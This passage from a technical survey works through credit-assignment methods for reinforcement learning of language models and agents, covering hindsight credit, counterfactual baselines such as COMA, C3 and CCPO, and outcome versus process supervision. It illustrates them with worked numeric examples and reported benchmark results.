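The first equality is Bayes' rule. The second holds because the token determines the next prefix, whose value is the chance of success from there. *GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) derives the same identity for agents in deterministic environments. A distribution over the whole vocabulary thus reduces to two values, which a critic or a set of restarts could already estimate.

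The return-conditional formula then gives each token of a correct answer a credit of 1 − V(s)/V(s′). In the four-step example, with each step treated as one action, the numbers are:

| Step | Value before | Value after | Hindsight ratio | Hindsight credit | Value change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Finds the substitution | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | +0.44 | +0.4 |
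| 3. Makes a sign error | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.33 | −2 | −0.6 |
| 4. Repairs it and finishes | 0.3 | 1 | 3.33 | +0.7 | +0.7 |

The sign error receives −2, rather than its true advantage of −0.6, because only correct answers receive nonzero credit. The formula multiplies by the return, so every token gets zero in the seven in ten answers that fail after the error. Averaged over all answers containing the error, its credit is 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6.

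The hindsight credits in this answer add up to −0.86, although the return for a correct answer to this prompt is 0.5 above the baseline. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) compares credit formulas on five desirable properties. One of these, efficiency, requires the credits to add up to the gain in return over a baseline, and COCOA also fails to meet it.

The credit becomes unstable when the next value is small. Suppose a mistake reduces the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.01. The mistake gets no blame in the 99 out of 100 answers that fail, and a credit of 1 − 0.5/0.01 = −49 in the one that recovers. A group of eight answers will almost never include a recovery, and when one does, a single token dominates the update.

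Hindsight credit is less noisy than the credit from a critic at λ = 1, which is R − V(s), unless the token cuts the chance of success by at least half. If Q is V(s′) and A is the advantage, Q − V(s), then the mean squared hindsight credit is A²/Q, while that of R − V(s) is A² + Q(1 − Q). The first is smaller whenever Q is more than half of V(s). Hindsight credit has no noise for a token that doesn't change the chance of success, which is an advantage when most tokens are irrelevant. But it needs both V(s) and V(s′), and a trainer who knows both can use V(s′) − V(s), which has the same average, never has a larger mean square, and can also assign credit to tokens in wrong answers.

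Another weakness of the formula is that it relies on Harutyunyan and colleagues' assumption that every action can lead to every return. A token that writes a wrong final answer can't lead to a reward of 1, so it always gets a credit of 0 instead of −V(s). If the prefix has a value of 0.5, a token that leaves a 10% chance of success gets an average credit of 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, while a token that makes success impossible gets 0, so training favours the second token. Meulemans and colleagues note that the return-conditional form is biased in many environments, and this is one way the bias arises with binary rewards.

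Changing the reward for a wrong answer from 0 to −1 spreads the blame more evenly between failed and correct answers. The ratio for failure is (1 − V(s′))/(1 − V(s)), which for the sign error is 0.7/0.1 = 7. The error then gets a credit of −(1 − 1/7), or about −0.86, in each failed answer and still −2 in each correct one. The average is −1.2, twice the earlier figure, because the gap between the two rewards has doubled. Adding a constant to both rewards would change nothing with an ordinary baseline, but in this formula it changes how noisy the credit is.

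### Showing the model the outcome

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HCAPO, which prompts the language model itself instead of training a hindsight classifier. After an agent finishes an episode, HCAPO adds the successful outcome to the prompt and computes the probability the model now assigns to each action the agent took. Each action's score is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, adjusted by a temperature. Scoring text is much faster than generating it, and the scoring pass took about 8.3% of training time.

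HCAPO divides each score by the average score of all actions in the episode, clips the result and multiplies it by the discounted return. It then normalises the product across the group and adds it to GRPO's advantage. A mask removes negative hindsight credit from successful episodes, so a mistake that the agent later repaired receives no penalty.

This differs from the hindsight ratio in two ways. The denominator should be the policy's probability of the same action without knowledge of the outcome. Tan and colleagues call that probability intractable because there are so many possible actions. Adding up the probabilities of every phrasing of the same action would be hard, but the probability of the particular text the agent wrote is the product of its token probabilities, which the trainer already computes for PPO's update. Tan and colleagues justify the episode average by the law of total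 probability, but that law averages the probability of one action over different outcomes, whereas HCAPO averages the probabilities of different actions under one outcome.

The substitution can reverse the ranking of actions. Suppose an episode has a routine action and a decisive one. The model assigns the routine action a probability of 0.99 whether or not it is given the outcome, and the decisive action 0.1 without the outcome and 0.5 with it. The true ratios are therefore 1 and 5. HCAPO instead divides both hindsight scores by their average, 0.745, and gets 1.33 and 0.67, so it raises the credit for the routine action and lowers it for the decisive one.

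HCAPO also averages over different episodes. The state-conditional formula multiplies the ratio by returns from all episodes, whichever action was taken, while HCAPO multiplies it by the return of an episode that already contains the action. Even an exact ratio would then give an average of V(s′)²/V(s) instead of the correct action value, V(s′). For the substitution in the four-step example, this average is 0.81/0.5 = 1.62, although the action value can't exceed 1. Actions in the same state are still ranked correctly, but the size of their credit is wrong.

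HCAPO still improved on GRPO. On WebShop, its agents also finished in about 5.8 steps on average, compared with 7.8 for GRPO's. Tan and colleagues report that redundant actions, which they define as those with a hindsight score of at most 0.9, became rarer during training. This measure has the same flaw as the denominator, because it would count a decisive but unexpected action as redundant, and measured redundancy would fall in any policy that was becoming more predictable.

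### Success rates on a graph of states

Zhu and colleagues use the identity directly and estimate the two values by counting. Their method, GraphHCA, pools eight episodes of the same task into a graph, merging identical states of the environment. Each state's success rate is the average of its successors' rates, weighted by how often the agent took each action and multiplied by 0.95 per move to favour shorter paths. The credit for a move is the logarithm of the hindsight ratio:

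log V(s′) − log V(s)

For the four-step example, this gives credits of 0, 0.59, −1.10 and 1.20. Logarithms turn the product of the ratios into a sum, so the credits add up to log(1/0.5), or 0.69. They also make the negative credits from small values less extreme, so a fall from 0.5 to 0.01 now gets −3.9 instead of −49. However, the credits now measure relative changes, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.1 gets as much credit as a rise from 0.1 to 1, even though it adds far fewer wins.

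GraphHCA then standardises the credit among all moves from the same state. This subtracts log V(s), which those moves share, and leaves a ranking of the next states by their estimated value. Little of the hindsight idea remains, because the success rate is, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, the value function of the policy that produced the episodes. The method is in effect a table of values on a graph with merging paths, the setting where temporal-difference learning does best.

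GiGPO compares actions taken from the same state by the outcomes of their episodes, and GraphGPO uses the length of the shortest observed path to the goal. Both papers report success rates on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and on WebShop. They test Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and average the results over three runs.

| Method and reporting paper | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
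|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, in Tan and colleagues | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO, in Tan and colleagues | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| HCAPO, in Tan and colleagues | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| GRPO, in Zhu and colleagues | 71.1 | 73.4 | 64.1 | 75.4 |
| GiGPO, in Zhu and colleagues | 89.5 | 93.8 | 74.2 | 82.0 |
| GraphGPO, in Zhu and colleagues | 91.0 | 94.1 | 81.3 | 82.0 |
| GraphHCA, in Zhu and colleagues | 95.7 | 96.9 | 81.3 | 82.4 |

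HCAPO's lead depends on which baseline figures are used. Tan and colleagues took their GRPO and GiGPO figures from earlier papers. Against the figures in Zhu and colleagues' table, HCAPO scores below GiGPO in all four columns and below plain GRPO on WebShop with the larger model. Its lead over GRPO on ALFWorld is large with either set of figures. With the larger model and an optional step that spreads credit over neighbouring actions, HCAPO reached 96.9% on ALFWorld, the same as GraphHCA.

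GraphHCA outperforms GraphGPO by 4.7 and 2.8 points on ALFWorld and by almost nothing on WebShop. An ablation supports averaging outcomes over successors. When Zhu and colleagues used the best successor instead, the smaller model's ALFWorld score fell from 95.7% to 90.1%, close to GraphGPO's 91.0%. Building the graph and computing the credit took less than 0.1% of each training iteration.

None of this carries over to a written derivation. GraphHCA gives no step credit to a state with only one outgoing move, and once two derivations differ by a token, their prefixes never merge again. On a mathematics problem, GraphHCA is therefore the same as GRPO except at the few places where answers branch. Even for agents, merging states is safe only if the chance of success depends on the environment's current state and not on how the agent got there. This assumption is more plausible for Zhu and colleagues'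 agents, which remembered only their last two interactions, than for an agent that keeps its full transcript.

### Contribution or knowledge of the answer

In self-distillation, the policy learns to imitate a copy of itself that also receives the correct answer or feedback on the attempt. The copy's probabilities directly determine which tokens become more likely, whereas a privileged critic uses such information only to predict the reward.

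If the copy's probabilities were the exact hindsight distribution, imitation would be a sound credit rule. The gradient that moves the policy towards that distribution at prefix s is

Σₐ h(a | s, R = 1) ∇log π(a | s) = (1 / V(s)) Σₐ V(s′ₐ) ∇π(a | s)

where s′ₐ is the prefix after token a. The sum on the right is the ordinary policy gradient at that prefix. Imitation therefore pushes in the right direction and credits every possible token at once, with extra weight on prefixes where success is unlikely.

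However, a prompted copy's probabilities describe what the model would write if it were given the answer, while the hindsight distribution describes what the uninformed model tends to write in answers that turn out correct. Suppose the answer to a problem is 42 and the policy has a probability of 0.6 of testing a small case next. The copy has no need to explore, so it gives that step a probability of 0.1. Treating 0.1/0.6 as a hindsight ratio would imply that testing the small case cuts the chance of success to a sixth, when the test might well raise it. Zhang makes a similar point about HCAPO, whose scores depend on the model's own estimate of what would have happened, and adds that knowing the outcome is not enough to separate luck from contribution.

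Under the exact distribution, the hindsight ratio can't exceed 1/V(s), because a value can't exceed 1. On a prompt that the policy solves half the time, no opening token can be more than twice as likely in hindsight. If the copy raises the probability of opening with "42" from 1% to 90%, its ratio of 90 exceeds this limit and must come from knowing the answer. Imitating the copy would train the policy to state a result before deriving it.

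The second property is that the hindsight probabilities for success and failure must average to the policy's own:

V(s) h(a | s, R = 1) + (1 − V(s)) h(a | s, R = 0) = π(a | s)

Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.2 at a prefix with a value of 0.5, and the copy gives it 0.3 when conditioned on success. The copy should then give it 0.1 when conditioned on failure. A trainer can check this with one more scoring pass and an estimate of V(s). A copy could satisfy both conditions and still be wrong about a particular token. The direct test is to restart the model before and after that token, divide the success rate after it by the success rate before it, and compare the result with the copy's success-conditioned probability divided by the policy's probability.

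## Counterfactual baselines

A counterfactual baseline estimates what the outcome would have been if the agent had taken a different action, whereas hindsight credit estimates how likely the action was given the outcome. Counterfactual baselines come from research on teams of agents that share one reward, where an agent can be rewarded for work that others did.

### Difference rewards

An agent's difference reward is the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received if that agent had taken a fixed default action:

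Dᵢ = R(all actions) − R(the same actions, but the default for agent i)

The second term doesn't depend on what agent i did, so a change of action that raises Dᵢ raises the team's reward by the same amount. According to *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, the subtraction also removes some of the noise from the other agents' activity.

Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, applied this approach to routing data through networks. They illustrate the problem with six drivers who split evenly between two routes, so that each driver's cost is 83. When a new shortcut joins the routes, the drivers spread over the three possible paths and each driver's cost rises to 92. Suppose two drivers have chosen each old route and one has chosen the shortcut. The sixth driver's own cost would be 92 on the shortcut and 93 on an old route, so a selfish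 driver takes the shortcut. But the sixth driver also slows the others down, and the total cost rises by 153 if the sixth takes the shortcut and by only 125 if the sixth takes an old route. If the default action is staying at home, the difference reward is the negative of this increase, so it favours the old route.

Difference rewards have two practical problems. Someone has to choose the default action, and computing the second term usually requires a simulator.

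### COMA

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, introduced a method called COMA that avoids both problems. It replaces the default action with an average over the actions the agent might have taken, a variant that *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls the aristocrat utility. It also replaces the simulator with a critic that sees the full state and every agent's action during training. If u stands for all the agents' actions, u₋ᵢ for those of the other agents and hᵢ for what agent i has observed, then agent i's credit is

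Aᵢ = Q(s, u) − Σₐ πᵢ(a | hᵢ) Q(s, u₋ᵢ, a)

Suppose two agents each attack or wait with equal probability, and the critic's values are:

| | Agent 2 attacks | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 attacks | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Agent 1 waits | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If agent 1 waits while agent 2 attacks, the joint action is worth 0.5. An ordinary baseline, the average value of 0.45, gives both agents +0.05. COMA computes a separate baseline for each agent by averaging over that agent's possible actions while holding the other agent's action fixed. When agent 2 attacks, the joint action is worth 0.9 if agent 1 attacks and 0.5 if it waits, so agent 1's baseline is 0.7 and it receives 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. When agent 1 waits, the joint action is worth 0.5 if agent 2 attacks and 0.1 if it waits, so agent 2's baseline is 0.3 and it receives 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2. Each baseline uses the other agent's action, but it still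 meets the independence condition because the agents choose simultaneously.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each unit was a separate agent with a limited field of view. The table gives average win percentages over 35 runs per method.

| Battle | Hand-coded rule | Q − V with a central critic | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 83 | 87 |
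| 5 marines | 66 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 63 | 39 | 47 |

The two learned methods differ only in the baseline, so the counterfactual baseline seems to add 4 to 10 points, although the smallest gap is within the margin of error. The hand-coded rule beat both learned methods on the mixed team.

With a single agent, there are no other actions to hold fixed, and COMA's baseline becomes

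Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a) = V(s)

When the language model is treated as a single agent, COMA's credit is the ordinary advantage, so COMA by itself adds nothing to token-level training. Treating each token as a separate agent doesn't help either. Later tokens respond to earlier ones, so a baseline that held the later tokens fixed would violate the condition that a baseline be independent of the action it evaluates.

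### Subtracting luck

An ordinary baseline uses only what was known before the action. In *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) let the baseline include later information too, provided that the action did not influence it. They describe a girl who plays football with strangers, makes mistakes and still wins because a teammate turns out to be very good. If she expected a 50% chance of winning, an ordinary baseline reinforces everything she did. But her play did not affect the teammate's skill, so the baseline can include it. It would then predict a near-certain win, and her credit would be close to zero.

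In general, let Φ be some hindsight information that is independent of the action given the state. The credit is then

G − V(s, Φ)

where G is the return and V(s, Φ) is the average return given both the state and Φ. The expected gradient is the same as with V(s), and the credit's variance is never higher.

The agent has to learn Φ from complete episodes. In Mesnard and colleagues' method, one network summarises the episode and is trained to make the summary predict the return. A second network is trained to predict the action from the summary, and a penalty discourages the first network from including information that makes this prediction easier. Without the penalty, the summary could reveal the action, and the baseline would cancel the action's effect on the return.

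The researchers tested this on a grid world where the agent can pick up a key in the first room, collect ten apples in the second and, if it has the key, open a door in the third for a reward of 1. In the hard version, each apple is worth either 1 or 10, fixed at random for the episode. An agent that collects every apple gets either 10 or 100 from them, 45 below or above the average, and this variation makes the single point from the door hard to detect. The new method solved this version quickly and consistently. An ordinary actor-critic agent needed about three billion steps to open the door 80% of the time, and both forms of hindsight credit assignment also did worse than the new method. When every apple was worth 1, the actor-critic agent did as well as the new method.

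A simpler test showed how imperfect independence can hurt performance. The agent chose a number, and its reward depended on how close it came to a target, plus noise. With a lot of noise, the new method clearly beat an ordinary policy gradient. With very little noise, its performance fell because the learned summary still contained some information about the action, so the agent attributed some of the reward it had earned to chance.

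### What counts as luck in text

When a model is just writing text, the only randomness after a token comes from sampling later tokens. Mesnard et al. and Pignatelli et al. both count an agent's later actions as luck when crediting an earlier one. The luck that affects a token is therefore the set of random numbers the sampler draws after it. A baseline may use these numbers because they don't depend on the token, but it may not use the later tokens themselves, because the model chose them after reading the earlier one. For example, a later line that repairs a sign error reveals that the error occurred.

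In the four-step example, suppose a single random number between 0 and 1 stands for all the later draws, and a continuation succeeds if the number is below the value of its prefix. A continuation from the sign error then succeeds if the number is below 0.3, while one from the line the model usually writes there succeeds if it is below about 0.9. If the error is rare, the baseline is close to the outcome that the usual line would have had with the same number.

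| Random number | Outcome after the error | Outcome after the usual line | Credit for the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Above 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average is −0.6, the true advantage. The error now receives no credit in the correct answer, because the usual line would also have succeeded. The main benefit is that the usual line's credit is close to zero in every answer, whereas a critic at λ = 1 would give it +0.1 in successful answers and −0.9 in failed ones.

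In practice, the trainer has to restart the model from the other line, with the same random numbers, to see how that line would have turned out. The two continuations soon differ, and the same random number then selects different words, so a draw that helps one line may hurt the other. Mesnard and colleagues note that several causal models can fit the same data, so the data alone usually can't show which random draws should be paired.

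Predictable tokens rarely need a new continuation. Suppose the baseline is the outcome after one alternative token, sampled from the model at the same prefix. If the original token had a probability of 99%, the alternative is nearly always the same token. Continuing from it with the original random numbers would then reproduce the original answer, so the credit must be exactly zero. But a long answer can still contain hundreds or thousands of less predictable tokens, and each would need its own continuation.

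Tools add randomness from outside the model. Suppose a search service is down in 20% of episodes, regardless of what the agent does. The agent always fails when the service is down and succeeds 75% of the time when it works. Its overall success rate is 0.6, so with an ordinary baseline, a search query receives −0.6 credit in every outage. A baseline that accounts for the outage gives the query zero credit instead, and the mean squared credit across all episodes falls from 0.24 to 0.15. An accurate critic can achieve something similar by predicting the value just before and just after the tool replies, so that the change between the two, which is due to luck, can be left out of the query's credit.

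However, the outage must not depend on the query. If a badly written query makes the search time out, a baseline that includes the timeout predicts failure and assigns the query no blame. The agent could then keep writing queries that time out, and training would never discourage them.

### What the language-model methods replace

Four methods apply counterfactual comparisons to language models. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu, 2026) masks spans of a model's reasoning, while *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) blanks out combinations of spans. The other two methods are for teams of models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces CCPO, which removes one model's message. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces C3, which replaces a message with alternatives.

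| Method | What it replaces | Replacement | Later text | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span masking | One span of reasoning | Padding tokens | Kept | The model's probability of its final answer |
| SCAR | Combinations of spans | Blanks | Kept, unless also blanked | A reward model's score |
| CCPO | The first model's message | Nothing | Generated again from the prompt | The task reward |
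| C3 | One message | Other messages from the same model | Generated again from that point | The task reward |

Rescoring existing text takes much less compute than generating new text, but it keeps the later text fixed and so can miss a line's effect on what the model wrote next. For example, if a later line repeats a result, masking the line that derived it may hardly change the probability of the answer, even though the model might never have written the later line without the derivation.

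### Span masking

Khandoga and colleagues calculate the importance of a span as

log P(answer | full reasoning) − log P(answer | reasoning with the span masked)

They do this for up to ten spans per answer, mostly calculations and sentences. They convert the importance scores to weights between 0.5 and 4 and multiply each token's group advantage by its weight. The weights are always positive, so training still reinforces the sign error in a correct answer, only more or less strongly. The weights also depend on the tokens the model chose, so the method no longer follows the gradient of expected reward.

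The researchers trained three small models on GSM8K, with three runs each. The baseline was DAPO, the refined version of GRPO, with uniform weights. One control used random weights, and the other used inverted weights, which favour the least important spans. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Model | Uniform | Importance | Random | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.4 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 81.9 |
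| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.6 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 78.2 | 78.9 | 78.1 | 76.4 |

The gains are about one percentage point, and only the gain on Qwen2.5-3B is statistically significant. Inverting the weights did worse than uniform weighting on all three models, which suggests that the scores contain some useful information. But chains of calculations were about 11 times as common among the most important spans as among the least important, so a simple rule that gives extra weight to every calculation might work equally well. Khandoga and colleagues did not test such a rule.

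The size of the effects also raises doubts about the masking. Masking lowered the log-probability of the answer by between 50 and 500 for about three-quarters of the spans. By the published formula, a drop of 200 makes the answer about 10⁸⁷ times less likely, far more than losing one calculation should. Unless the published figures use another unit or the scored answer is very long, the padding itself probably disrupts the model.

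### Shapley values

When spans depend on each other, the credits found by removing one span at a time may not add up to the text's score. Suppose a text scores 1 with both its spans, 0.2 with only the first, 0.4 with only the second and 0 with neither. Removing the first span lowers the score by 0.6 and removing the second lowers it by 0.8, so the credits add up to 1.4. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, instead averages a span's contribution over every order in which the spans could be added. The first span adds 0.2 if it is added first and 0.6 if it is added second, for an average of 0.4. The second span adds 0.4 if it is added first and 0.8 if it is added second, for an average of 0.6, so the credits add up to 1.

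Calculating Shapley values exactly for N spans requires scoring all 2ᴺ combinations, or about a million for 20 spans. SCAR reduces the number of combinations by using phrases or sentences as spans and grouping them according to the structure of the text. Cao and colleagues report that SCAR learns faster and reaches higher reward-model scores than ordinary PPO and attention-based credit on sentiment control, summarisation and instruction following. Unlike attention weights, Shapley values can be negative.

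These tasks all had a reward model that could score incomplete text. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives the full reward R to every combination that includes the last line and 0 to every other combination. The Shapley value then assigns the whole reward to the last line, where it already was. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a combination's value should ideally be the expected reward when the model rewrites the missing spans. That definition would work with a verifier, but every combination would need new samples.

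Cao and colleagues also claim that SCAR preserves the optimal policy because the credits add up to the original score. As with attention-based credit, this guarantee does not hold under PPO. A later span can change the Shapley value of an earlier one, and PPO leaves that change out of the later span's credit.

### Removing an agent from the team

CCPO trains a pair of models in which a Thinker writes some reasoning and a Solver uses it to answer. To credit the Thinker, the trainer also has the Solver answer the prompt alone, and subtracts that reward from the pair's reward:

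Δ = R(Thinker and Solver) − R(Solver alone)

The Solver's separate attempt doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so it is a valid baseline. (Without the Solver there would be no answer, so the Solver's own reward combines the results of the joint and separate attempts.)

A valid baseline may not reduce variance. If the pair and the Solver alone each succeed half the time, independently, then Δ has a mean square of 0.5, the same as with no baseline. Subtracting a group average instead would reduce it to 0.25. When CCPO is combined with GRPO, the trainer also subtracts the group average afterwards. This cancels the Solver's average success rate, so the baseline contributes only the random variation of the Solver's separate attempts. The comparison with the Solver alone therefore gives no information about which of the Thinker's messages was better, apart from any effect of CCPO's additional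 reward shaping.

In the GRPO experiments, CCPO beat a shared reward on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 1.0 to 2.2 points on all four models. Other results were mixed. On AMC problems, CCPO gained 10 points with Llama 3.1 8B and lost 12.5 with Qwen2.5 7B. With GSPO, OLMo 3 7B scored 2.6 points lower on MATH500 under CCPO than under the shared reward. CCPO also used more computation than the shared-reward runs.

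Chen and colleagues criticise this kind of comparison because removing an agent puts the others in a situation they don't normally face. The Solver may do badly alone just because it normally receives a plan. They show that the resulting bias is the same for all of an agent's possible messages at that point. It therefore doesn't affect which message looks best, but it can distort comparisons between agents.

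### Replacing a message

C3 applies VinePPO's restart method to whole messages. The trainer restores the run to the point just before a message, samples several alternatives from the same model and lets the rest of the team finish after each one. A message's credit is its average reward minus the average for the other alternatives. The team runs again for each alternative in Chen and colleagues' paper, although Zhang describes C3 as replacing a turn with a default, generally without a rerun.

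Chen and colleagues tested how well C3 ranks alternative messages in a team where one model writes a plan and another writes the solution. Rankings from four continuations per message correlated at 0.69 with rankings from 16 fresh continuations. Two sets of 16 correlated at only 0.73, so four continuations ranked the messages nearly as well as 16. A critic trained on the same data reached a correlation of 0.29.

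With n alternatives and c continuations of each, the variance of the noise in a message's credit is

σ²n / (c(n − 1))

where σ² is the variance of the reward after a given message. The number of agents does not appear in this formula, and measurements on teams of up to ten agents matched it closely. However, the differences that C3 has to detect were much smaller in the ten-agent team. When the researchers split the continuations in half and compared the two rankings of the opening message, the correlation was 0.64 for two agents and 0.01 for ten. In the longest chain, the ranking was essentially random.

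C3 was compared with MAPPO, which uses a critic, and MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same credit. All three methods started from the same four-billion-parameter Qwen model. With a limit of 512 tokens, C3 scored 82.8% on MATH500, MAGRPO 74.5% and MAPPO 69.3%, averaged over five runs. On GSM8K, C3 and MAGRPO tied at 93.4%. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and a single run per method, C3 improved the average over four benchmarks by 2.3 points and MAPPO by 1.2, while MAGRPO became unstable. These smaller gains suggest that part of C3's lead at 512 tokens came from learning to finish within the limit, although the two settings used different benchmarks. With the 2,048-token limit, C3 also used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO because it reuses the text before each restart.

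### What reruns and logs can establish

Zhang states two propositions about when such comparisons measure a causal effect. The first concerns reruns. Suppose a researcher restores the same state twice, takes the original action once and a reference action once, and continues both runs under the same rules. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of

E[ R after the original action − R after the reference action ]

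An action's credit depends on the reference action and the rules for continuing, so the same action can have several correct credit values, and the researcher has to state which reference and rules were used. In the four-step example, the sign error's credit is −0.6 relative to the model's average line. If the model makes the error 10% of the time, its other lines must have an average value of 0.97 to give an overall value of 0.9, so the error's credit relative to those lines is −0.67. If a stronger model writes the continuations and always repairs the error, the credit is close to zero.

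The restored state must also include everything that affects the outcome. Chen and colleagues accept either recording and restoring a relevant variable or sampling it again from the correct distribution. If neither is possible, the guarantee no longer applies.

Zhang's second proposition is that a text log alone may not reveal even whether an action helped or hurt. His proof uses a hidden variable that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, an action that always equals it, and a reward that is always 1. To make this concrete, suppose an agent repairs a server by restarting it or clearing its cache. The agent can see a status light, but the log leaves it out. The agent restarts the server when the light is red and clears the cache when it is green, and the repair always works. Two different worlds could produce this log:

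| Light | Action in the log | Reward in the log | World 1: restart | World 1: clear | World 2: restart | World 2: clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Restart | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Green | Clear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Restarting is better than clearing the cache by 0.5 on average in the first world and worse by 0.5 in the second. The log is the same in both because it contains no restarts under a green light and no cache clears under a red one. No analysis of the log can therefore distinguish the two worlds, however many episodes it contains. Restoring the server to each condition and trying both actions would distinguish them immediately.

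The example works only because the agent saw something that is missing from the log. During training, the log usually contains every token the model read. The model's choice at a given prefix then depends only on that text and the sampler's random numbers, so it can't be correlated with anything hidden. The average reward after each action therefore identifies that action's effect, even if the agent sees only part of its environment. The average may not identify the effect if the log omits an image, a truncated tool output or another agent's message that influenced the choice.

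## How much finer credit improves training

Rerunning an episode can show what one action contributed, but training can work without measuring this for every action. Uniform credit already gives the right gradient on average, so finer credit can only reduce the number of answers needed for training. The reduction depends on how much the noise in uniform credit slows learning.

### Why uniform credit works as well as it does

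With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, uniform credit gives every token of a correct answer a weight of 1 and ignores wrong answers. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026), a report on a small mathematics model, shows that this update points in the same direction as that of rejection fine-tuning, in which the developer samples answers, discards the wrong ones and trains the model to imitate the rest. Ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions also gives every token the same weight, and models learn well from it.

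A rough calculation shows how many answers uniform credit needs to detect a useful habit. Suppose a model checks its signs in half of its answers, and checking raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points. If about half of all answers are correct, the difference in average reward between answers with and without the check has a standard error of about 1/√n for n answers. With 400 answers the standard error is 0.05, so the benefit is twice the standard error. A habit that adds only 1 point needs 40,000 answers to reach the same ratio. Prignano and colleagues' first reinforcement-learning run used roughly 11 batches of 5,632 answers, so the first habit would be detectable within one batch, while the second would take most of the run.

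Answer length doesn't appear in this calculation, but it matters indirectly because a long answer contains more decisions, most with small effects, and uniform credit adds the same noise to all of them. The habit also has to recur across problems, because a decision that arises in only one problem may have evidence from only eight answers.

Prignano and colleagues give two reasons to expect uniform credit to become less effective. The first, which Parthasarathi and colleagues also argue, is that the group average becomes a poor baseline late in a long answer. The second is that, as a model improves, a failure in an otherwise reliable derivation may come from only a few decisions. Both are hypotheses, but the second fits the calculation, because once a model has learned the habits with large effects, those left to learn mostly have small effects.

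Agents may reach this point sooner. Zhang describes a failure called the echo trap, in which agents trained with GRPO settled into repeating the same tool call with the same parameters. The developers of RAGEN, a framework for training agents, found this failure and blame noisy episode-level credit, which does not separate useful exploration from repetition.

### Outcome and process supervision

Finer credit could also come from more informative data, with a score for each step (process supervision) instead of one score for the finished answer (outcome supervision). Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, outcome supervision needs at most polynomially more data than process supervision does.

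They assume a fixed set of n episodes, each with H steps, all collected by one policy. Every step has a true reward, but the learner sees only the total R. It first fits a reward function r whose step rewards add up to the observed totals as closely as possible, by minimising

Σ ( r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R )²

where the outer sum runs over the episodes. It then passes the estimated step rewards to any algorithm that needs them. If the true reward function is among M candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most a constant times

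H^(3/2) √( C log(M/δ) / n )

C measures coverage as the largest ratio of how often the evaluated policy takes an action in a state to how often the data-collecting policy does. Standard results for step-level rewards depend on the same C, so withholding those rewards weakens the guarantee by only a factor polynomial in H.

For example, a corridor has 20 rooms, each with two doors to the next, and the data come from a policy that picks doors at random. A policy that always goes left uses each left door twice as often as the random policy does, so C = 2. A simpler analysis would require the data to cover complete routes, but the always-left route appears only once in about a million episodes.

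The proof relies on routes that share rooms. If the fitted function overrates one route to a room, it can still get that route's total right by underrating the steps after the room. But other routes also continue from that room, so their totals would be too low and the error would show up in the data.

In text, each state is the whole prefix, so two different sequences of tokens never lead to the same state. If each state in the corridor likewise recorded every door chosen so far, C would be about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of states and actions reduces to coverage of whole trajectories when a model appends tokens to a context. The theorem still holds in this case, but its bound is informative only if the new policy stays close to the old one. C is at least the product of the probability ratios of all the tokens in an answer, which can become very large even when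 each ratio is close to 1.

Verifiable rewards make the theorem even less relevant. In the theorem, the step rewards add up to the outcome reward. With a verifiable reward, every step reward except the last is zero, so revealing them would give the learner no new information. Human annotators add information beyond the outcome by marking whether each step is valid, even in an answer that the verifier accepts. The theorem does not cover such labels, although Mou and colleagues cite it as evidence that process reward models have no statistical advantage.

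Experiments suggest that labeling each step of a solution helps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained reward models on the same solutions with three kinds of label: step labels from a larger process reward model, outcome labels from that larger model, and outcome labels from checking the final answer. Each trained model then picked the answer it rated highest out of 500 for a problem. Step labels beat both kinds of outcome label at every amount of data. Outcome labels from the larger model also beat those from the final-answer check, which accepts correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. The experiment tested how well reward models select answers, so it doesn't show how much step labels would improve reinforcement learning.

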